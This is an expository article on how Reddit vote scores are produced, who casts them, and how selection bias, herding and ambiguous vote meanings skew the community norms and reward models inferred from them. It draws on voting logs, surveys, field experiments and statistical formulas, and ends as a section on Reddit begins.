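# Who votes on online platforms, and how that skews the norms inferred from their reactions

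## What does a vote record, and how does it become a claim about norms?

Many online platforms let readers react to a post or comment by clicking an upvote, downvote, like, or thumbs-up button. The platform adds up these reactions, displays the total, and often uses it to decide what later readers see. Social scientists use the same totals as evidence of what a community approves of, and AI developers use them to train models that score text roughly as people would. Both use the reactions of people who clicked to draw conclusions about a larger group, most of whom did not click.

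Suppose a comment on Reddit, a site made up of more than 100,000 topic forums called subreddits, has a score of 45. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 45 when Reddit took the count. That could mean 45 people upvoted the comment and nobody downvoted it, or that 245 upvoted and 200 downvoted, in which case the voters were close to evenly split. The score also doesn't show whether fifty people read the comment or fifty thousand, so it isn't enough to conclude that the subreddit approves of the comment.

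### From a population to a score

Any claim about norms is about the norms of a particular group, its target population. For the comment with 45 points, that could be the subreddit's readers, its members, or the general public. The choice matters because people drop out at every step between the population and the score.

Some people never visit the platform. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the error categories of survey research to data from online platforms, calls this gap platform coverage error. Its example for Reddit is a 2013 survey that found users were mostly young, white and male. The survey is old and Reddit has since grown a great deal, but growth does not remove the problem. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) reported more than 500 million visitors in December 2023 but a daily average of about 73 million in that quarter, so most of a month's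 visitors are also absent on the day a given comment appears.

Some visitors cannot vote because, as Mills notes in a working paper on how Reddit's voting system functions, users must first sign in to an account. This rule may soon exclude fewer visitors, but only because fewer people will be able to visit without an account. Hutchinson reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) that by August 2026 Reddit was already restricting access for people who do not log in, and describes a wider shift in that direction in a November article, *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (2026). If people without accounts stop reading, the voters will become more representative of Reddit's readers but no more representative of the public.

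A visitor also has to see an item before voting on it. Reddit's administrators gave Mills the full voting record for March 2009. In the largest subreddit at the time, about 70% of the roughly 150,000 posts had only the one vote Reddit adds automatically on submission. Mills thinks it more likely that nobody saw many of these posts than that readers saw them and found them unremarkable. A low score is therefore poor evidence of disapproval, since it looks the same whether a community rejected a post or never saw it.

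Most people who see an item do not vote on it. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) puts the share of daily visitors who vote on what they view at 0.25%, but this is a rough guess rather than a direct measurement.

Subtracting downvotes from upvotes discards more information. A post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes gets the same score as a post with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, and the ranking formula that Mills describes would rank the two equally if they were submitted at the same moment. These are very different cases for someone studying norms, because the first community is divided and the second shows no sign of division.

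### What the platform publishes and what it keeps

Reddit does not release enough data for a researcher to separate that score of 45 into upvotes and downvotes. The site used to show a total for each, but it inflated both by the same amount, so only the score was accurate. Reddit calls this "vote fuzzing" and used it to keep the owners of voting bots from working out whether their votes had counted. Mills describes a user who could not understand why a report of artillery fire between North and South Korea had almost 5,000 downvotes in a world news forum, and a Reddit employee had to explain the fuzzing.

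Reddit later dropped the separate totals and gave each post a score and an upvote ratio, the share of all votes that are upvotes. As *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) points out, anyone who has both can recover the counts. If the score is *S* and the ratio is *r*, the total number of votes is

$$n = \frac{S}{2r - 1}.$$

A post with a score of 45 and a ratio of 55% would have 450 votes. Near an even split, though, a small error in the ratio changes the total a lot. If the ratio is correct only to the nearest percentage point, the true total for that post could be anywhere from about 410 to 500, and at an exact tie the formula can't give a total. Fuzzing also alters the ratio, so *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) queried Reddit ten times for each post and averaged the answers. The method works only for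 posts, because a comment, like the one with 45 points, has a score but no ratio.

Voters' identities are even harder to find out. The version of Reddit's privacy policy dated July 1, 2026, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, lists the contents of a public profile, including username, past posts and comments, karma (a running tally of the reactions a user has earned) and trophies. Votes are not on the list. To learn who reads and who votes, *Consumers and Curators* (2017) had to recruit participants and record their page views and votes through a browser extension. Mills used a rare alternative, a month of data from inside the company.

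An outsider can rarely calculate a participation rate, the probability that a reader who sees an item votes on it, because the number of readers is missing. An outsider also cannot compare voters with non-voters, or check whether the same few hundred accounts produce the high scores across many threads. Sen and colleagues warn that when online traces are not linked to users, a researcher cannot assume that each trace comes from a different, independent person.

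### What the voter may have meant

Even if all of that information were public, it would not show what each of the 45 people was expressing. Reddit's guidance, as paraphrased in Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit's Rating System*, is that users should upvote what contributes to the conversation and downvote what does not contribute or is off-topic. Under that rule, a reader who disagrees with a well-argued comment should still upvote it.

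Other sources describe the same button differently. Pew Research Center defines voting as a way for users to give their opinion of a post or comment. *What Is Reddit?* says an upvote means that the voter likes the content, or at least thinks it is worth other people seeing. Somebody might upvote an appalling news story, for example, because they think more people should know about it. People also upvote for everyday reasons, such as amusement at a joke or thanks for a useful answer, so one upvote can have half a dozen meanings.

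Local custom further changes what a vote means, and can reverse it. In r/unpopularopinion, members are supposed to upvote unpopular opinions and downvote popular ones (*Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, 2019). If they follow this rule, a score of 45 is a sign that voters do not share the view. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer company for programmers, tells users of its workplace product to upvote contributions that are useful and clear and show research effort, which is closer to grading than to agreeing.

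Voters may not have read the thing they are voting on, either. Only about 17% of the participants in *Consumers and Curators* regularly opened a post's content or its comments before voting, where "regularly" means at least 80% of the time. For the rest, a good share of votes must have been reactions to a headline or a thumbnail image. (This applies to posts more than to comments, which a reader usually sees in full.)

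People also hold votes back. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of twelve political subreddits and received 439 responses. Members were less likely to upvote a post if they thought its opinion was in the minority. If people don't upvote a view they agree with because they think the forum opposes it, the score will understate support for that view, even if the forum has a rule about what votes mean.

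### Two kinds of norm

"Norm" is also ambiguous. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of.

What most people do and what most people approve of are two kinds of norm that usually agree, but not always, and experiments on littering used cases where they differ. In one, researchers left handbills on the windshields of cars in a hospital parking garage, after either covering the floor with litter or cleaning it. Almost everyone disapproves of littering, yet 41% of drivers dropped the handbill in the dirty garage, against 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the gap widened to 54%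 against 6%. A 2021 replication, which FORRT's *Social Norms* summarises, again found that the surroundings affect littering. It also found that even one piece of litter can lead people to litter, whereas the original theory predicts that a lone piece makes them more careful. The distinction between the two kinds of norm does not depend on which is right.

On a forum, the descriptive norm is what members commonly post and how they commonly behave. A vote seems to express approval, which would make it evidence of the injunctive norm, but a reader can upvote a cruel joke because they enjoyed it and still think that people should not make such jokes there. That such jokes get upvotes is a descriptive claim about voting behaviour. Inferring the injunctive claim that members think the jokes are acceptable there requires assuming that the voters were judging conduct.

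According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. These expectations go beyond approval, and a vote total does not record them. It may well help to create them, though, because members can see what earns points.

Data can partly show how far scores reflect conduct rather than what people like reading. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Posts framed as broad prompts for discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Each standard deviation of readability raised the odds by about 40%, and toxic language lowered them by about 5%. These estimates are causal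 only if no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score, which is a strong assumption. The researchers also found that the subreddits' written rules mostly concern civility and formatting and say little about the qualities that raised scores. They call this a "policy-practice gap" and suggest that the rules should teach what voters reward. But the rules may set out what members owe each other while votes show what they enjoy, in which case there is little reason to expect the two to match.

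### From scores to reward models

A reward model is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good people would judge the response to be. Developers then use that number to train another model, or to choose among its outputs. The usual training material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

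$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(R_a - R_b)$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the preferred responses tend to get higher ones.

Votes are easy to convert into this form. If the comment with 45 points answered the same question as a comment with 12, a developer can label the first as preferred. Unless the developer adds a rule about margins, 45 against 12 then counts the same as 45 against 44. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, and the model cannot learn from such a pair whether people liked both comments or disliked both. It is also possible that nobody compared the two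 comments. A paid annotator reads two responses side by side and picks one, but the people who voted on one forum comment may never have seen the other.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Who made those comparisons matters as much. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) uses a definition in which a higher score means that the raters who generated the data are more likely to prefer the response. With forum votes, those raters are whoever happened to be signed in, reading and inclined to click.

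Developers accept votes as training data partly because commissioning human judgments costs money. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic noted that good data from human interaction may be expensive. They therefore trained their preference models first on large public collections from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on smaller sets of commissioned judgments. The models needed fewer of those judgments to learn well as a result. Votes used this way provide a rough starting point that later data correct, which asks less of them than representing a community's norms.

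Votes can also have an indirect influence. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) graded the contents of preference datasets with an existing reward model whose training data included SHP, a collection of preference pairs built from Reddit votes. Reddit voters therefore slightly influenced which examples in those datasets counted as good.

Other researchers explicitly infer norms from scores. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat upvotes as signals of local approval, label 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits by score, and propose that a model trained to predict those labels could serve as a reward model for each community. The comments date from 2016 and early 2017, and the dataset excludes those that moderators removed or authors deleted. At best, such a model would learn what those forums' voters rewarded at the time among the comments that remained.

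Vote data is less freely available than it was. According to Fortune (2024), Reddit had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million by early 2024, with terms of two to three years, and was offering its data for AI training. Votes are still plentiful, and developers don't have to recruit the voters.

### Whose approval, and with what error

The losses on the way to the score can be put in one expression. For each person *i* in a target population of *N* people, let $w_i$ be the chance that the person both sees the comment and votes on it, and let $v_i$ be +1 if the vote would be up and −1 if it would be down. Leaving aside votes from bots and from people outside the population, the expected score is

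$$E[S] = \sum_i w_i v_i = N\left(\bar{w}\,\bar{v} + \mathrm{Cov}(w, v)\right).$$

The bars stand for averages over the population. To make a claim about the community, we need the average $\bar{v}$, provided that an upvote means approval. The covariance term is selection bias. It is positive when people who would upvote the comment are more likely to see it and vote than people who would downvote it, and negative when they are less likely to. It can easily determine the sign of the result. Suppose 10,000 people read the comment, of whom 4,000 like it and 6,000 dislike it. If 3% of those who like it and 1.25% of those who dislike it vote, the comment gets 120 upvotes and 75 downvotes, for a score of 45.

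Sen and colleagues would class the covariance as a representation error, and a mismatch between a vote and the approval it supposedly expresses as a measurement error. Collecting more votes corrects neither error. The question for any score, or any reward model trained on scores, is whose approval it estimates and with what error.

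## Who votes, and how far can that move the result?

A score misleads when people who approve of a comment are more or less likely to vote than people who disapprove. Platforms do not publish the data needed to measure that difference, but a month of Reddit's voting log and a year of volunteers' browsing records each supply part of that data.

### A month of Reddit's voting log

Mills (2009), in *"Social News" web-sites with democratic interfaces*, broke down Reddit's vote log for March 2009 by account. After Reddit removed 890,000 votes that its anti-cheating code had rejected, the log held 3,446,522 votes on posts from 102,232 accounts. Reddit told Mills that the site had 5,664,590 visitors that month, counted by IP address, so the number of accounts in the log equalled about 1.8% of the number of visitors.

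The true share of voters was lower, because the log includes the upvote that Reddit adds automatically to every new post. About 37,000 accounts did nothing that month except submit posts, which leaves about 65,000 that chose to vote, or 1.1% of visitors. Both percentages are approximate, since a person who reads at home and at work has two IP addresses, and everyone in an office may share one.

A few thousand accounts cast most of the votes:

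| Votes per account, March 2009 | Accounts | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,217 | 1% |
| 2–10 | 34,528 | 4.6% |
| 11–50 | 20,394 | 14.2% |
| 51–200 | 9,870 | 28.4% |
| 201–500 | 2,869 | 25.7% |
| More than 500 | 867 | 26% |

The 3.7% of accounts that voted more than 200 times cast 51.7% of the votes. (Mills gives 2.8% in the text, but that figure covers only accounts with 201 to 500 votes.) This matters most to someone who averages over many posts, because the same accounts vote on post after post and their quirks may not cancel out. If those accounts share a taste, it skews every average in the same direction.

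It is harder to say which way heavy voters move the result, because they evidently did not all vote alike. Of all votes, 76.5% were up and 22.9% were down, and 61% of accounts never cast a downvote. Yet 12 of the 30 heaviest voters cast more downvotes than upvotes. The heaviest voter cast 23,776 votes, 95% of them down. At about 770 votes a day, that account may have been automated, and it cast nearly 3% of the month's downvotes. But when Mills sorted the accounts into 58 clusters by their behaviour, the account at the centre of the heaviest-voting cluster had cast almost no downvotes.

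They did tend to have older accounts, and so did the people who voted early. Mills found seven clusters whose central account typically voted among the first ten on a post, and in six of them that account was among the oldest 40% on the site. Long-standing users therefore had most of the influence over new posts when a vote can most affect whether anyone else sees them.

These findings date from when Reddit was much smaller. The site had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026), so the 1.1% figure may no longer hold. Mills's log also doesn't include votes on comments.

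### A year of browsing by 309 users

Voting logs don't record which posts people viewed but didn't vote on. For *Consumers and Curators*, Maria Glenski and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame used a browser extension that logged every click, page load and vote. Between August 2015 and July 2016, it collected 1.8 million actions from 309 people who had volunteered after seeing posts about the project on various subreddits. They were signed-in users keen enough to join a study, so the data leave out readers without an account.

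Even these users rarely voted. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their actions, though this is not quite a participation rate because the actions include page loads and clicks. More active users cast more votes, but votes were hardly a larger share of their actions. Total activity accounted for only 4% of the variation in that share.

Over a whole year, the heavy voters in this sample were mainly heavy users, so adding up their votes gives extra weight to people with time to spend on Reddit. Unequal voting would be much easier to defend if the people who voted more also cared more, because vote totals would then usefully give extra weight to strong feelings. That may be partly true for a single comment that makes someone angry enough to click.

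The participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73%) they had opened neither the content nor the comments first. That figure probably overstates how carelessly they voted, because some headlines contain the whole joke and the extension could not detect whether someone had already read the article on the newspaper's site.

The researchers found no link between voting often and skipping the reading, though they had expected one. Removing the heaviest voters from a dataset would therefore not remove the uninformed votes.

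Votes on comments outnumbered votes on posts by more than four to one in this sample, so Mills's log, which omits comment votes, may well be missing most of the votes. The sample is also too small to describe any one community's voters, because most of its subreddits had only one participant who voted there. Glenski and her colleagues deliberately studied how people voted rather than what they voted for. Neither study links people's opinions to their chance of voting, and the bias depends on that link.

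### Voters, commenters and posters

Researchers know more about who posts on platforms than about who votes, but data on posters may not describe voters well. In Mills's log, about 43,000 accounts voted and never posted, about 37,000 posted and never voted, and only about 22,000 did both. A study of people who post would miss roughly two-thirds of the voters.

The best evidence on commenters comes from an experiment by Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited 520 Americans through Reddit advertisements and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits of about 87 people each. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, the groups discussed 20 political issues and filled in weekly surveys. Members of two groups could earn $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, two groups received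 reminders to stay civil, and two served as controls.

The design's great advantage is that it covers people who wrote nothing. An ordinary dataset of comments has no record of them, but in this study they had answered a survey before the discussion began. In all, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and one person wrote 114. The researchers defined lurkers as those who wrote no comments, and left out people who joined and then ignored the study altogether.

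People were more likely to lurk if they found the group toxic, polarised and disrespectful. No demographic trait predicted lurking. Among people who did comment, though, those who found the group toxic and polarised wrote more, as did men, people with a strong interest in politics, and people who thought their own views were far from the group's. A hostile atmosphere seems to keep some people from commenting and lead others to comment more.

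Causation may run the other way in some cases. Participants reported their impressions during the discussion, so a person who wrote a hundred comments may have found the group hostile because of the replies. The sample was also left-leaning, well educated and unusually interested in politics, and the comments were mild for online political argument. Payment spread commenting somewhat more evenly across participants. Reminders about civility had no detectable effect, though there was little incivility to reduce.

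Oswald and colleagues did not study who voted. Voting is quick and anonymous, so people who fear hostile replies have less reason to hold back a vote than a comment. Zhao and colleagues' survey of political subreddits is consistent with this. Members said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of views that matched what they took to be the forum's opinion and 65.4% of views that did not. The gap was wider for posting. The reluctance to speak up that distorts comments therefore seems to affect votes too, but less.

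Voters can still choose only among the comments that people have written, so if the moderates in a thread keep quiet, the most-liked comment will be an immoderate one. Votes may also affect who keeps commenting. In the experiment, people whose earlier comments had received upvotes tended to comment more on later days. However, the researchers did not assign those votes at random, so better commenters may have both earned more votes and had more to say.

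### Testing the 90-9-1 rule

According to a popular rule of thumb, 90% of an online community only reads, 9% contributes occasionally, and 1% produces nearly everything. Writers who repeat the rule seldom check it. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, uses it to argue that the study's own figures understate inequality because they exclude people who never comment. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) acknowledges that the rule's numbers may not be exact.

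The rule is hard to test because different versions count different activities. *Consumers and Curators* uses it to describe the readers, editors and creators of Wikipedia, which has no upvoting. *Lurking in Social Networks* (2014) puts people who "like" things in the 9%, along with those who comment or edit. Under that version, 10% of Reddit's visitors in March 2009, or about 566,000, should have voted, posted or commented. Mills's log has 102,232 accounts that voted or posted, so the rule would hold only if about 460,000 others had commented without doing either.

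The rule also implies that far more people will do easy things than hard ones. Voting is much easier than finding something to post, yet nearly as many accounts posted that month (59,000) as voted by choice (65,000). Spam may be part of the reason, since someone promoting a website has an incentive to post but not to vote.

On other platforms the rule fails in the opposite direction. Tubefilter's *About half of the adult TikTok users in the U.S. have posted* (2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of adult users had posted at least one video. That figure counts anyone who has ever posted, while Mills's covers one month, which explains some of the difference. On Twitter, Pew found that the most active 25% of American adult users wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults in the summer of 2021, which is very unequal but still involves a much larger share of users than 1%.

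Contributions are concentrated among a small share of users on every platform studied. The proportions depend on the platform, the period, the action, and whether the denominator is visitors or accounts, so neither 9% nor 1% can be used in a calculation as a participation rate.

### Who uses Reddit in the first place

Reddit's users are far better documented than its voters. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026, by web, post and telephone, and 25% said they ever use Reddit. The share was 18% in 2021 and 26% in 2025, so growth among American adults has levelled off.

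| Group of US adults | Ever use Reddit (2026) |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |
| High school education or less | 12% |
| College graduates | 36% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 16% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 36% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% |

Reddit users still differ sharply from non-users in age and education, which are the traits to worry about for many questions about norms. But the gap between men and women has narrowed to four points, and Black adults are as likely to use the site as white adults (26% and 25%), so the old picture of Reddit as a site for young white men is now only partly right.

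But "ever use" includes somebody who reaches a Reddit thread from a search engine twice a year and has no account. The people who vote are a small part of that 25%, and the survey doesn't show whether they are younger, more male or more Democratic than the rest. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* found that in both parties, users with moderate views were more reluctant to post about political or social issues, but this finding is also about posting and may not hold for votes.

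### How 60% approval becomes a score of −80

Little is known about how readers' opinions affect whether they vote, but an example shows how a difference in voting rates could reverse the result. Suppose that 10,000 people read a comment and 60% of them approve of it. Approvers vote at a rate of 2% and disapprovers at 5%, perhaps because annoyance is a stronger reason to click than mild agreement. The 6,000 approvers then cast 120 upvotes, and the 4,000 disapprovers cast 200 downvotes. The comment has a score of −80 and an approval rate among voters of 37.5%. Anyone judging by the votes would conclude that the community dislikes the comment, even though most of its readers approve of it.

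Odds show what has happened more clearly than percentages. If *p* is the share of readers who approve, *a* the rate at which approvers vote and *d* the rate at which disapprovers vote, then

$$\frac{\text{upvotes}}{\text{downvotes}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{d}.$$

Suppose 6,000 readers approve of a post and 4,000 disapprove, a ratio of 1.5. If 2% of those who approve vote and 5% of those who disapprove do, the ratio of participation rates is 0.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.6, or 120 upvotes to 200 downvotes. The same percentage change in either ratio has the same effect on the result, and the votes alone cannot separate readers' opinion from the difference in turnout.

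If everyone had voted at the average rate of 3.2%, the comment would have scored +64. The covariance between voting and approval lowers that by 144 points, to −80.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters here. Rates of 0.2% and 0.5% would give the same 37.5%, and so would 20% and 50%. This table gives the share of upvotes for other combinations:

| Readers who approve | Equal rates | Disapprovers vote 1.5 times as often | 2.5 times | 5 times |
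|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 75% | 75% | 67% | 55% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 64% |

Disapprovers need to be only 1.5 times as likely to vote as approvers to erase a 60% majority, but nine times as likely to erase a 90% majority.

The same multiplication applies at each earlier step between the population and the vote. According to Pew, Democrats are 1.6 times as likely as Republicans to use Reddit. If there were equal numbers of both, an opinion that every Democrat holds and every Republican rejects would split the public 50–50, but it would split Reddit's users 62–38 before anyone voted. If Democrats on Reddit were also 1.5 times as likely to vote, the two ratios would multiply to 2.4 and the votes would split 71–29.

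Nobody has measured the ratio for an ordinary comment. The closest evidence is a pair of percentages from Zhao and colleagues, 65.4 and 83.0, whose ratio is 0.79. These come from members of political forums saying what they would do, and they compare views that seem in or out of favour rather than approvers and disapprovers of one comment. If ratios usually stay between 0.79 and its inverse, 1.27, then an observed approval of 37.5% could come from a true approval anywhere between 32% and 43%, and it is safe to conclude that most readers disapprove. If they range from 0.4 to 2.5, the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 60%. Whether to trust a lopsided score therefore depends heavily on which range is right, and there is little evidence to settle that.

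### Why more votes do not help

If the 320 voters were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be about five points either way, so true approval would lie between roughly 32% and 43%. True approval is actually 60%, well outside that range. The error comes from who votes, so collecting 32,000 votes instead of 320 would not by itself correct it.

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact expression for the error. Write 1 for each reader who approves and 0 for each who does not, so that the average is the approval rate. Then

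$$\text{average among voters} - \text{average among all readers} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here *f* is the share of readers who voted. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinion varies among all readers. For a yes-or-no opinion it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when opinion is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. What Meng calls the data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation between voting and approving across all readers, with voting also written as 1 or 0. It is zero when voters and non-voters approve at the same rate, and negative when readers who disapprove are more likely to vote than those who approve.

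The proof starts with the average among voters, which is the share of all readers who both vote and approve, divided by *f*. Subtracting the average among all readers leaves the covariance of voting and approving, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, which here are σ and $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing it by *f* gives the expression above.

For the comment with −80 points, *f* is 0.032, the square root is 5.5, σ is about 0.49 and ρ is about −0.084. Multiplying the last three gives −0.225, the fall from 60% to 37.5%. When only 3.2% of people vote, the formula multiplies the correlation by 5.5, so a correlation that most researchers would consider negligible is enough to produce this fall. The multiplier grows as the share who vote shrinks.

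The 320 votes are about as accurate as a random sample of five readers. A random sample of *n* readers has a typical error of about σ/√*n*, which equals the votes' error of 0.225 when *n* is 4.7.

If a million people read the comment, with the same opinions and voting rates, there are 32,000 votes, the score is −8,000, and approval among voters is still 37.5%. Because *f*, ρ and σ haven't changed, the votes are still worth about five random responses. But the conventional margin of error has shrunk to half a point, which makes the wrong answer look more certain. This would not happen in a random sample, where ρ arises only by chance and tends to get smaller as the population grows. When people choose for themselves whether to vote, there is no reason to expect ρ to shrink.

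Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. In polls that together reached about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. That was enough to make the polls about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

Bradley and colleagues (2021) reported a more extreme case in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, one survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The government was also counting doses, so researchers could check the surveys against the true figure. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's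 survey overestimated it by 14. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week but more careful recruitment, came much closer to the true figure.

Both of the large surveys had already reweighted their respondents to look more like the population, which platforms do not do with votes. Votes are also likely to be less representative because readers see a comment before deciding whether to vote, so their opinion of it can directly affect whether they vote, while people who join a survey mostly agree to take part before they see the questions. However, a forum's readers may agree with each other more than the American public does, and where σ is small there is less room for error.

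### When unequal participation does no harm

Low turnout alone is fairly harmless. If 60% of 10,000 readers approve and each reader has a 3.2% chance of voting, whatever their opinion, there will be about 192 upvotes and 128 downvotes. Approval among voters will also be 60%, give or take five points.

A difference between voters and non-voters skews a comment's score only if it is related to their opinion of the comment. Suppose readers under 30 vote four times as often as older readers. If 60% of both groups approve of a comment, 60% of the votes will still be upvotes. Such agreement is quite plausible for a comment about how to fix a bicycle chain but not for one about pensions, so the same voters can be a good sample for one thread and a bad one for the next. A demographic comparison of voters and readers would therefore not be enough to show which scores to trust.

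Many uses of votes need only a ranking, which can stay correct even when one side votes much more than the other. If disapprovers are 2.5 times as likely as approvers to vote on every comment, a comment with 60% approval gets 37.5% upvotes and one with 80% approval gets 62%, so ranking by share of upvotes keeps them in the right order. Ranking by score may not, because the score also depends on how many people saw each comment. Even the share of upvotes can give the wrong order if the ratio differs between comments. If both sides vote equally often on a bland comment with 50% approval, it gets 50% upvotes and ranks above the comment with 60% approval. Provocative comments seem the most likely to draw votes from their opponents, so the ranking is most at risk when they are compared with bland ones.

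Sometimes the voters are the target population. To predict which posts will do well on a subreddit, a model only needs to learn what voters there reward, so votes are the right data, however few people cast them. But it is a mistake to describe that model as having learned what the community approves of, because the community also includes readers who don't vote.

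## How much do the first votes decide?

Even if the voters on a comment were a perfect sample of its readers, their votes could still mislead. On most platforms, later voters can see how earlier ones voted. If that affects their own votes, a score of 45 reflects fewer than 45 independent opinions.

Herding occurs when seeing earlier votes changes how a person votes. Suppose somebody upvotes a new comment, raising its displayed score from 1 to 2. The next reader is then slightly more likely to upvote it than if the score were still 1. If she does, the reader after her sees a 3. The effect of one early vote can therefore keep growing, even if no single reader gives the score much weight.

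A visible score can affect later votes by changing readers' opinions or by changing turnout. A reader who would have downvoted a comment or been indifferent to it may upvote it because others seem to have liked it. Or a reader who liked the comment but wouldn't have voted may do so because the score drew attention to it. A score that raises turnout among supporters and opponents in equal proportion increases the total number of votes without distorting the share of upvotes, but one that changes how people vote distorts the share too.

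The cleanest way to test how much early votes affect later ones is to cast some votes at random and see how people vote afterwards. Ordinary vote records don't settle the question, because a comment that gets upvotes early and more upvotes later may simply be good. Asking people is not much help either, though *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their voting.

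### Random votes on 101,281 comments

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit an upvote, a downvote or nothing from December 2010 to May 2011. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got the upvote, 1,942 got the downvote and 95,290 got neither. Users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments. Gizmodo's *How Upvote/Downvote Sites like Reddit Breed Irrational Herd Behavior* reports more than 10 million views, or about three votes for every hundred views.

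The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. This increase is relative, so if 3% of first viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, about 4% would do so after a false upvote. Comments with a false upvote had final ratings 25% higher on average.

The 25% increase amounted to about half a point on average, since the site's mean rating was 1.9, according to *The Problem With Online Ratings*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Sinan Aral, one of the three researchers. The false upvote also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which was rare on that site. One early vote therefore gave some comments a real advantage but didn't determine how most of them scored.

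Readers did not correct the false upvotes. Comments that received them did not differ significantly from the control group in the number of downvotes, according to *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the paper at length. Comments given false downvotes attracted further downvotes but an even larger number of upvotes, and *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant.

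Readers corrected false downvotes but not false upvotes. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who has run his own experiments on social influence, told MIT News that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users tended to vote up in general. The researchers did find that tendency, and they found that both kinds of false vote led more people to vote. On a site where most votes are up, extra voters help a comment even if a downvote drew their attention to it.

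The researchers detected herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It is hard to explain why business and economics would differ. The 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each, so the study may have missed small effects in some of them. If the pattern is real, it is inconvenient for anyone studying norms, because many disputes about norms take place in politics and culture.

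Herding also depended on whether the reader was a friend or an enemy of the commenter. Aral reports that friends were quicker to follow a positive rating and to counter a negative one.

### Changed votes or extra voters?

As a hypothetical example, suppose that of every 1,000 first viewers of an untouched comment, 30 upvote it and 10 downvote it. After a false upvote, the 32% increase brings the upvotes to about 40. If downvotes don't change, turnout rises by a quarter, from 40 votes to 50, and the share of upvotes rises from 75% to 80%. If the false upvote had instead increased upvotes and downvotes by the same proportion, there would have been about 13 downvotes.

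The unchanged downvotes therefore suggest that turnout was not the whole explanation. But the false vote might still have drawn in more people who usually upvote, without changing how anybody votes. The researchers could check this because they had followed the same users across many comments. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says they found little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of person, and some evidence that similar people now cast a larger share of upvotes. He concludes that changed opinion was at least one significant part of the effect.

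Aral puts it more strongly, writing that negative raters were becoming positive ones. That may go slightly too far, since people can go along with a crowd without changing their minds. But that distinction matters little to anyone using the votes as evidence.

### The same idea on Reddit

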